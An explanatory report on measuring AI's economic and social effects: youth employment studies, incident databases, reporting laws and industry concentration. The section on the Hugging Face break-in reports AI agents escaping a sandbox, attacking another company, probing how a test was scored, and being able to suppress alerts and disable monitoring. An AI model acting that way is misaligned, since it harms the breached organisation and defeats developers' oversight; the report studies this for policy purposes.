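The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month.

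The three economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10 percent in the other three. The economists report that employment among the exposed young workers is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (89 compared with 110, if both started at 100). They found no comparable gap among older workers.

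Earlier versions of the study reported a decline of 13 percent with data to July 2025 and 16 percent with data to September 2025. Those versions compared groups of workers within the same firm to remove the effect of the firm's overall growth or decline. The 19 percent figure comes from a simpler method, which accounts for part of the increase from 16 percent. The simpler method gives a gap of 15 percent for July 2025, so the gap did widen over the following year.

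The within-firm estimate has become less certain. The economists improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing codes. When they applied the original version's filters to the new data, the decline for the most exposed fifth shrank by more than half, to about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. For the next most exposed fifth, it remained at about 12 percent. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) acknowledges that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

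Most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to leave their jobs, the opposite of what mass layoffs would cause. The economists used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment of young workers fell where automation was common, but not where people mainly used AI as an aid. The link with automation was strongest for the youngest workers and weakened with age. The economists consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the decline.

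The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now update the main results every month in the *Canaries Dashboard*. According to a summary there by ADP's chief economist, Richardson, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in July 2026 was 3 percent lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and flat in the least exposed jobs. July was the 34th month in a row of year-over-year decline for the highly exposed group. ADP Research had put the annual decline for June at 4.3 percent. Since the figure can move by more than a point in a month, the smaller decline in July is only weak evidence of a recovery.

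The 34 months began in October 2023, but the economists first published the pattern 22 months later, in August 2025. The payroll records existed throughout that time. With the dashboard running, a similar change in another group of workers could become public within weeks, if the dashboard tracks that group.

The dashboard also shows that employment of young women in the most exposed fifth has shrunk by 4.5 percent a year since November 2022, compared with 2.5 percent for young men. Young women have also done worse than young men in the least exposed fifth, so exposure within an occupation explains little of the difference. The lab attributes the AI-related difference mostly to the jobs women hold. About 44 percent of women in the sample work in the most exposed occupations, compared with 32 percent of men.

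### Graduates and the mix of occupations

A Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, *Graduating into Disruption*, compares new graduates by how exposed their college majors are to AI. Among graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

The payroll study, by contrast, found little change in base pay. The results may be compatible because the payroll study groups people by job, while the other study groups them by major. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as a shop worker in the payroll study, so her lower pay doesn't affect the average for programmers. The other study still counts her with computer science graduates. Everyone in that study has a degree, so a general fall in demand for graduates can't easily explain its result.

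Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has looked for unusual changes in the mix of occupations across the whole economy. A common way to measure such change is to take each occupation's share of employment at two dates, add up the differences regardless of sign, and halve the total. If three occupations went from 50, 30 and 20 percent of workers to 45, 32 and 23 percent, the differences would add up to 10 points. Half of that is 5, meaning that 5 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

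According to Goldschlag, the lab's 2025 study found no significant change in how workers were spread across occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the 2026 update found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in aggregate employment. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn found no evidence of a relationship after adjusting for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations.

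These results are consistent with the payroll study, because the group it identifies is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. According to the payroll study, about 57 percent of that age group worked in the two most exposed fifths. Together, these figures suggest exposed young workers were about 4.2 percent of all workers. An 11 percent fall in their number would lower total employment by less than half a percent, which would be hard to notice in a national index.

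### What a sample of 300 can detect

The Budget Lab relies on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly survey of more than 65,000 households. Its sample represents the country better than ADP's customers do, but Goldschlag warns that it is too small to study groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one month's survey includes 300 young people in exposed occupations and that 6 percent of them are unemployed. For a simple random sample, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of people. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/300), or about 2.7 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3 to 8.7 percent, so a rise to 8 percent would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

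A change between two months is even harder to detect, because both figures are uncertain. If the figure rose from 6 to 8 percent, the margin of error on the change would be about 4.1 points. The survey would need roughly 1,250 such people each month to cut that margin to 2 points, and even then it would miss a real 2-point rise about half the time.

Analysts can instead combine several months of data. Surveying 300 different people each month for a year would give 3,600 answers and a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The actual improvement would be smaller because the CPS surveys the same households several times. Collecting the answers would also take a year, so officials would learn of the rise long after it began.

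With 50,000 records, the margin of error on a 6 percent rate is about 0.2 points, so a 2-point rise would be obvious in a single month. A payroll file contains only people with jobs, so it can't provide an unemployment rate, but the same arithmetic applies to rates it can provide, such as the share of workers who left their employer.

A larger sample does not correct for selection bias, because the people in the data may still differ from those outside it. ADP's customers tend to be large firms, and the payroll study follows only firms that stayed in the records throughout. If young people who would once have joined those firms were joining start-ups instead, the study would record a decline in their employment even though they were working elsewhere.

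Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. In the ADP sample, employment of the youngest workers grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the national survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in the ADP sample and 21.3 in the national survey. Most of the disagreement was in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did better than others in the national survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of this. Even so, the 19 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for all young Americans in exposed jobs.

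### Did something else cause the decline?

Larger samples also don't remove confounding, which occurs when something other than AI affects the same workers. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs that require education, so rising interest rates, the pandemic and the spread of remote work may all have affected them differently from other occupations. Interest rates began rising eight months before ChatGPT's release.

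Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for them. The table shows how much more slowly employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. These figures come from firms that have been in the records since 2018 and, unlike the 19 percent figure, leave out the middle three fifths.

| Adjustment | Gap in growth (percentage points) | 95 percent margin |
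|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Remote work offered in job postings | 15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | ±7.8 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | ±10.4 |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | 8.0 | ±11.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. Dropping computer occupations also makes almost no difference, so the pattern isn't only a slump in technology hiring.

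Education matters much more. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the margin of error then includes zero. One possible reason is that the pandemic disrupted young graduates' schooling and made employers less willing to hire them. Another is that AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect. The economists cannot use the data to distinguish between these explanations, so they treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

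The timing is also in dispute. Frank and colleagues' 2026 paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, documents a decline that AI chatbots could not have started. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see a decline that began before ChatGPT in their own data. Relative to the least exposed occupations, the most exposed gained about 13 points early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and have since lost about 30.

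They reply that the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were roughly back to where they had been in 2018 and 2019. A simple return to normal should have stopped there, but the fall continued for another 17 points over more than three years, even after interest rates stabilised and began to come down.

This reply is a good argument that the pandemic boom isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that AI took over as the cause in November 2022. When the dashboard's run of annual declines began in October 2023, only about 4 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services. Larger firms used it more, and the question missed some kinds of use, but such low adoption probably couldn't have had a large effect on hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that with the broadest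 set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and it thinks the earlier ones probably had other causes.

Remote work is the most direct rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings to study the share of new hires who were junior. That share fell in occupations exposed to AI, but the link with AI exposure largely disappeared once they accounted for how common remote work was. Employers may be less willing to hire beginners when experienced colleagues aren't in the office to train them.

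Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on the ADP payroll records and got the opposite result. When the equation included both AI exposure and remote work, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share, but remote work did not. Since the equations were the same, the difference must come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used data that classified workers as junior by role, whereas the payroll analysis used age. The payroll study also found slower growth for exposed young workers in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

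But the payroll version of the test has its own timing problem. Compared with 2019, the link between AI exposure and a lower junior share was already about two-fifths of its 2025 size in 2022, a year that ended a month after ChatGPT's release. It was almost as large in 2018, before the pandemic or ChatGPT. The link grew later, but a series that moved this much without chatbots is a poor baseline for measuring their effect. Earlier research also suggests that firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards, so some of the apparent effect of one could be an effect of the other.

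Comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't have given mixed results. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI relative to those that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age as the payroll study, but changes within firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI, which is hard to explain if AI caused the decline. These comparisons are also hard to interpret because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A firm that was already planning to cut junior staff may be keener to buy AI, and a firm that hasn't adopted AI may still hold back on hiring because it expects to adopt it.

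The combined evidence is good enough to say that young people are having more trouble entering exposed occupations, at least in large firms. It also justifies watching them closely and offering help with job searches or retraining, which they need whatever the cause. A policy that depends on AI being the cause, such as a tax on automation, would need stronger evidence than these studies provide.

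### Are call centres shrinking or growing?

Call centres should be an easier case, because answering routine questions is one of the most common commercial uses of AI. The dashboard shows that employment of American customer service representatives has fallen noticeably among workers up to age 30 and grown among older ones.

Two job counts can show opposite trends and both be correct if they cover different countries. Suppose call centres employ 1,000 people in the United States and 500 in the Philippines, and then the American centres lose 100 jobs while the Philippine ones gain 40. A data firm that tracked both countries would report a 4 percent fall in employment, while a Philippine industry association would report an 8 percent rise.

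The two might also count different things. An industry association's figure could include firms that do accounting or data entry as well as answer calls. An association also has an interest in reporting growth, but that alone wouldn't make its count wrong.

In an exposure study, researchers could mistake jobs moved abroad for jobs lost to AI. If 40 of the 100 lost jobs in the same invented example went to the Philippines because wages are lower there, the American data would still record 100 fewer jobs in a highly exposed occupation. The pattern by age doesn't rule this out, because a company that kept its experienced staff but sent new work overseas would stop hiring beginners at home, just as it might if a chatbot were taking the calls. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to follow the same companies' staff in both countries and know which companies had installed AI.

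### Asking whether AI was the cause

A more direct approach is to ask employers. In the Census Bureau's BTOS, more than 95 percent of firms said AI had not changed how many people they employed. According to Goldschlag, the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Among firms that used AI, 44 percent used it to help workers do their tasks, 10 percent used it to replace tasks, and 11 percent said it had created new tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent said they had replaced only a small number.

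Because the BTOS counts every firm once, a few very large employers could cut thousands of jobs without moving these percentages much. The survey also depends on managers recognising AI's effect on jobs. A manager who dismisses two people after installing a chatbot can probably say why, but one who decides not to replace someone who left may not think of AI as the reason, especially if sales were also weak. This is a serious limitation if firms are adjusting mostly by hiring less, as the payroll study suggests.

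The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026 and described it in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). YouGov asked them, "Since 2023, have you lost a job due to AI", and gave the automation of previous tasks as an example. About 3 percent said yes, 95 percent said no, and most of the rest were unsure. About 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 percent reported a promotion related to it.

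The 3 percent represents fewer than 40 people. More importantly, the poll included nobody who was out of work. If AI had cost 1,000 people their jobs and 600 had found new ones, the poll would have missed the other 400. It would also have missed graduates still looking for a first job. Even graduates who had found work could not truthfully say that AI had cost them a job, because they would not know which vacancies employers had decided not to advertise.

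Dixon adds that workers often can't be sure why they lost a job. The employer's explanation may not help, because a company may prefer to blame new technology rather than poor sales. At the time of the poll, AI was reportedly a leading reason employers gave for layoffs, yet only a small share of workers said they had lost a job because of it. But layoff announcements cover only certain employers and count planned cuts, so they don't measure the same thing as the poll.

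Goldschlag warns that employers' answers will also become less useful as the effects of AI mix with those of other changes. Suppose a company with ten support staff installs an AI system in 2024 and needs only eight people the next year. Its manager can give a reasonable account of why. By 2029 the company may have changed its products, opened a second office and replaced both the AI system and the manager. If it then employs twelve support staff, AI may have created two jobs, or the company may have grown so much that it would need fifteen without AI. A new manager answering a survey in 2029 would have to choose between those explanations without having seen the company before it used AI.

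## How are harms from AI recorded, and what do the records miss?

Harms from AI are recorded in two main ways. Researchers compile public databases of incidents, mostly from news reports, and a few laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. Neither source can show how often AI causes harm, because the databases mostly miss incidents that journalists don't report, and the laws cover a narrow set of events and keep most of the details confidential.

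### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, run by a US non-profit, collects reports of "harms or near harms" that AI systems have caused in real use. Anyone can submit a report. Incidents are numbered, and the highest number on the front page in mid-November 2026 was 1828. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that incidents in the database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the 2024 total.

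The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a much larger list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It had about 19,533 entries on December 1, 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. These totals include both incidents and hazards. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

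The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automated process for identifying incidents and hazards in news reports. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, first from a summary and then from the articles themselves. If the articles point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. The OECD acknowledges that the results are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards.

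The list also contains things that few people would call incidents, so its total of 19,533 is not the number of times AI has hurt someone. The hazards for December 1 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset prices could collapse and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. In September the OECD monitor had two entries for AI executives' calls to slow down development. A breach of Canadian government networks also seems to appear twice on December 1, once alone and once combined with a British test on a simulated network.

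People edit the smaller database, which avoids some of these problems but makes the count depend on what the editors choose to research. Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident numbers in the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026, compared with 108 in his roundup for November to January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

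Old cases are also still being added. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years change as the database grows. A baseline for a given year could therefore differ depending on whether it was taken in 2025 or 2026.

Each incident also counts once, whatever its size. In mid-November the AI Incident Database listed a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. It also listed a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone.

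### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded incidents is U × h × r, where U is the number of times people use AI, h is the average number of harms per use, and r is the share of those harms that are recorded.

Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in a year and one use in 100,000 causes harm, which makes 100 harms. If journalists report a tenth of them, the database lists 10. The next year, people use the chatbot 30 million times, but it has improved and only one use in 200,000 causes harm, which makes 150 harms. Journalists have become more interested and report a fifth of them, so the database lists 30.

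The count in the database has tripled, while the number of harms has risen by half and the risk per use has halved. The database includes neither of the last two figures, but officials need the number of harms to plan help for victims and the risk per use to judge whether the product has become safer.

The OECD tries to adjust for growing interest in AI by comparing incidents with all news events about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the monitor, found that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI news was stable. The OECD now says the share has fallen. This comparison helps show whether the press is simply writing more about AI, but the share is a poor measure of harm, because a month of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if AI hurt just as many people.

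Media coverage also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. Coverage of a theme could decline because there is less harm, or only because editors have lost interest.

Better detection can raise a count, as in software security. Public registers list vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use against a program. Suppose the registers add 40,000 one year and 80,000 the next because researchers have begun to search with AI. Many of these flaws would have been in the software for years, so the doubling wouldn't show that software had become twice as dangerous.

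Suppose also that attackers exploit 1 percent of the recorded flaws in both years. They are then no more likely than before to exploit the average newly found flaw, but the number of exploited flaws still doubles, from 400 to 800. If the extra searching had found only flaws that attackers ignored, the share would have fallen to half a percent. Some of the increase could again come from better detection, this time of attacks.

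### Estimating what two lists miss

When two databases cover the same subject, statisticians can use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists estimate wild animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 50 appear in both. The first database contains 50 of the second one's 150, or a third. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is three times 200, or 600. The two databases together list 300 different incidents, so an estimated 300 are in neither. In general, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents in each database and m is the number in both.

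This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Lists compiled from press reports are not independent, because an incident that no journalist covers will be missing from both.

Suppose there were really 2,000 incidents and journalists covered 600 of them. The first database includes 200 of the covered incidents (a third), and the second includes 150 (a quarter). If the two selections are independent, 50 incidents (a twelfth of the 600) will appear in both. The formula again gives 600, so it leaves out the 1,400 incidents that journalists didn't cover.

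Even as an estimate of press coverage, 600 could be wrong. Famous cases tend to appear in both databases. If they raised the overlap to 75, the estimate would fall to 400, even though the number of incidents was the same. Matching errors have the opposite effect. If researchers missed 20 of the 50 shared incidents because the databases described them differently, the estimate would rise to 1,000. Applying this method to the two real databases would first require removing the OECD's hazards and duplicates.

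A list compiled from a different source, such as insurance claims or police files, would be more useful than another compiled from press reports. Mandatory reports from developers could also work, but only if someone could match them to the incidents in the databases.

### Laws that make developers report

California, New York and the European Union have each passed reporting rules for AI developers. The EU has one rule for powerful general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

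| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | What the public sees | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours | A yearly report from a new state office | No, due January 1, 2027 |
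| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No routine publication | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure failures | No routine publication | Due August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in 2025 |

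The definitions also differ. The EU's covers death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. California's is narrower. According to the National Law Review, it covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

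The text of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also gives developers 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, after they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the state is only required to review reports from developers. Large developers must separately send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. By default, they do so every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

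The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or other agencies. They may first remove what companies describe as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Outside researchers will not be able to match incidents in the yearly summary to those in the public databases, because the summary will be anonymous and aggregated. The state could do the matching itself and publish only the overlap.

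If the first summary reports no incidents, that will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that nothing met the definition, or that a company did not report an incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, Mission Local reports.

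### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The table shows how the facts emerged.

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| By July 16 | Hugging Face found that an AI agent system had broken in | Its own security monitoring |
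| July 16 | The public learned of the attack, but not whose AI it was | Hugging Face's website |
| July 19 to 20 | OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible | An internal alert and investigation |
| July 21 | The public learned that the agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI's website |
| August 10 | Legislators learned that the law had required no report | A public hearing |
| August 26 | The public learned that about 700 agents took part | An outside review that OpenAI requested |

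Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to make the attack public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives this sequence and dates the main attack to July 8 to 13. OpenAI's alert came only on July 19, and the company has since acknowledged that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

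The public learned none of this through SB 53. A state official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials knew, but not through the system California had set up for AI incidents.

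The law's 15-day limit would not have guaranteed an early warning even if it had applied, because it starts when the developer discovers the incident, and discovery depends on the developer's monitoring. In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California's attorney general noted that OpenAI had itself reported finding agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring inside the company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

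The case also shows how much an early record can change. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people first believed only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI (2026) first said that its models were looking for the answers to a test, but the outside reviewers, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded that most of the agents already had a way to produce answers and were trying to learn how the test was scored. The reviewers had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated the attack, so their report leaves much of the company's conduct unexplained.

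An automated database could record a story that developed over months as several events. The OECD adds articles to an event for up to four days and warns that its software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. The disclosure of July 16, OpenAI's admission five days later and the August reports could each become a new entry.

Incidents inside AI companies are especially likely to be missing from the databases. Researchers at MIT found that only 2 percent of reported incidents occurred before a system's release. The share may be low because testing is safe, or because outsiders seldom learn what happens in tests. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, and Reuters later tied OpenAI to an earlier one involving a German website. The number of known cases rose quickly because people began to disclose and investigate them, so the increase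 is weak evidence that such events had become more common.

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring companies to disclose attacks by their agents. Later that month OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after it was signed, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would probably have covered the July attack, but it might still leave out a model that escaped its test environment without threatening anyone else's data. Such near misses are often the earliest warning that containment is failing.

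### Testing a sample

Researchers can put the same questions to several AI systems and count the bad answers instead of waiting for reports. Because they know how many questions they asked, they can calculate what share of the answers were bad. These tests can also find errors that users never notice.

Suppose that before an election, testers ask each of several chatbots 100 questions about how to vote, and about a third of one chatbot's answers are wrong or outdated.

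The company behind that chatbot might object that the testers used its developer interface, which lets programmers connect their own software to the model, and that some safeguards were inactive there. The testers could respond by asking the same questions on the web version.

The web check may be too small to settle the dispute. If about a third of the 100 answers were wrong there too, the margin of error on the difference in error rates would be about 13 percentage points, so the test might not reliably detect safeguards that prevent ten wrong answers in every hundred. Testers can avoid much of this kind of dispute by testing the version the public uses and publishing the questions, dates and results for each interface.

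The average error rate across chatbots also differs from the rate users experience. If one chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time and another 33 percent, the simple average is 21.5 percent. But if nine in ten people use the better one, only 12.3 percent of the answers people receive will be wrong. To estimate the number of wrong answers, researchers would also need to know how many voting questions people asked. Estimating how many people missed a deadline or went to the wrong polling place because of a chatbot is even harder, since some who received a wrong answer would have checked it elsewhere.

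Sample tests are best for common failures. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 500 conversations would have about a 95 percent chance of missing it. Incident reports are more useful for rare, severe harms, because one well-documented case can reveal a danger that a small test would miss.

### Harms without a date

Both kinds of record work best for a distinct event, like a crash or a theft. California's reporting form has to include the incident's date and a short, plain description. Harm that builds gradually has no obvious date, and the people it affects may not realise they have anything to report.

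Harm that builds up gradually across many people often enters the databases only when someone sues. On December 1, 2026, the OECD monitor recorded a lawsuit by parents from eight US states, who allege that Google's AI tools in schools erode children's critical thinking and make it easier to cheat. The monitor lists this as one incident on the day of the news, whether or not the allegations are true. If they are true, the damage built up over months or years among a very large number of pupils. Researchers would learn more by comparing how pupils' results changed after schools introduced the tools with how they changed at similar schools that did not use them.

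Unfair treatment by software can also be invisible to the person it affects. The batch of incidents that Atherton describes includes an allegation that hiring tools from Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants. A rejected applicant can't tell from one rejection whether the software treats a whole group unfairly. Checking for that requires records of many applicants, which the employer or the software company holds. Only 5 of the 148 incidents in the batch were mainly about jobs, prices or other economic harms, but this reflects what reaches the news more than how common those harms are.

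Governments also know little about whether their own rules reduce harm. A report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found little evidence on whether measures to govern AI achieve their aims (described in Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). Officials often check whether an organisation has published principles or completed a risk assessment, but less often whether people are safer or better treated as a result.

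Incident reporting has the same problem. A count of reports filed measures how much paperwork the law produces, and it could rise because there were more incidents or because compliance improved. A better test is whether officials learn from the reports about serious incidents that they would not otherwise have learned of in time to act. California's law did not pass that test in July 2026. The institute also argues that the choice of what to measure is political. California limited most reports to death, injury and catastrophe, which left out violations of people's rights that the EU chose to include.

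## How can the concentration of the AI industry be measured?

An industry is concentrated when a few companies account for most of it. Governments track concentration because customers with few alternatives may pay more, and because a price rise or a failure at one supplier can affect everyone who depends on it. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms in a market. It ranges from near zero, when a market has very many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and officials presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

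Suppose four companies sell AI models and take 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the revenue. The index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10², or 3,000, so this market is highly concentrated. But some developers let anyone download their models for free. Suppose these free models account for 30 percent of all use, split evenly among six suppliers, and the four sellers split the rest in the same proportions as before. The sellers then have 28, 21, 14 and 7 percent of use, and the six others have 5 percent each. The index is now 784 + 441 + 196 + 49 + (6 × 25), or 1,620, which is below the threshold.

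Both calculations cover the same companies and differ only in how they define the market. The result also depends on how much people use downloaded models, which is hard to find out. The index would be 1,987 if these models accounted for 20 percent of use, and 1,792 if they accounted for 25 percent. An official who knew only that the share was between 20 and 25 percent could not tell whether the market was highly concentrated.

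A merger could cause concern under either definition. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If the sellers with 20 and 10 percent of revenue merged, the index would rise by 400, to 3,400. If downloaded models were included, the index would rise by 196, to 1,816, which is just enough for officials to presume harm.

### Counting each layer

An AI product depends on several kinds of company. Some design chips, some own the data centres that house them, some train models, and others build applications on those models. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, describe roughly these layers in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

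Chip companies rarely disclose exactly how many AI chips they sell. The fullest public estimates are in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combined earnings reports, analysts' figures and press coverage of five chip designers. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into Nvidia H100 equivalents based on peak speed. Its *AI Chip Owners*, for example, counts a million Google TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100s, although real performance depends on the task. According to Epoch AI, the capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so their shares of total capacity can change quickly.

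Google's TPUs show that the choice of market matters for chips too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts them at almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million worldwide. But the FTC's staff wrote in January 2025 that customers could only rent time on chips designed by Google, Amazon and Microsoft. An index of chips sold to outside customers would leave out about a fifth of the world's capacity and make Nvidia look more dominant. An index of chip designers would not show that Nvidia and AMD both rely on outside manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan.

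For data centres, researchers can estimate how much computing power each company owns. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 percent. Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

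The HHI for these shares would be fairly low. Meta had roughly 10 percent, which leaves about 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three had 12 percent each and every other owner was small, the index would be about 1,200.

The British market for rented computing power looks very different. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator, found that Microsoft and Amazon together took up to 70 percent of customers' spending on cloud services. If each had 35 percent, they alone would contribute 2,450 points. The British figure covers all cloud computing, not just AI, whereas the worldwide figure includes chips that companies keep for their own use. Meta, for example, has no cloud business.

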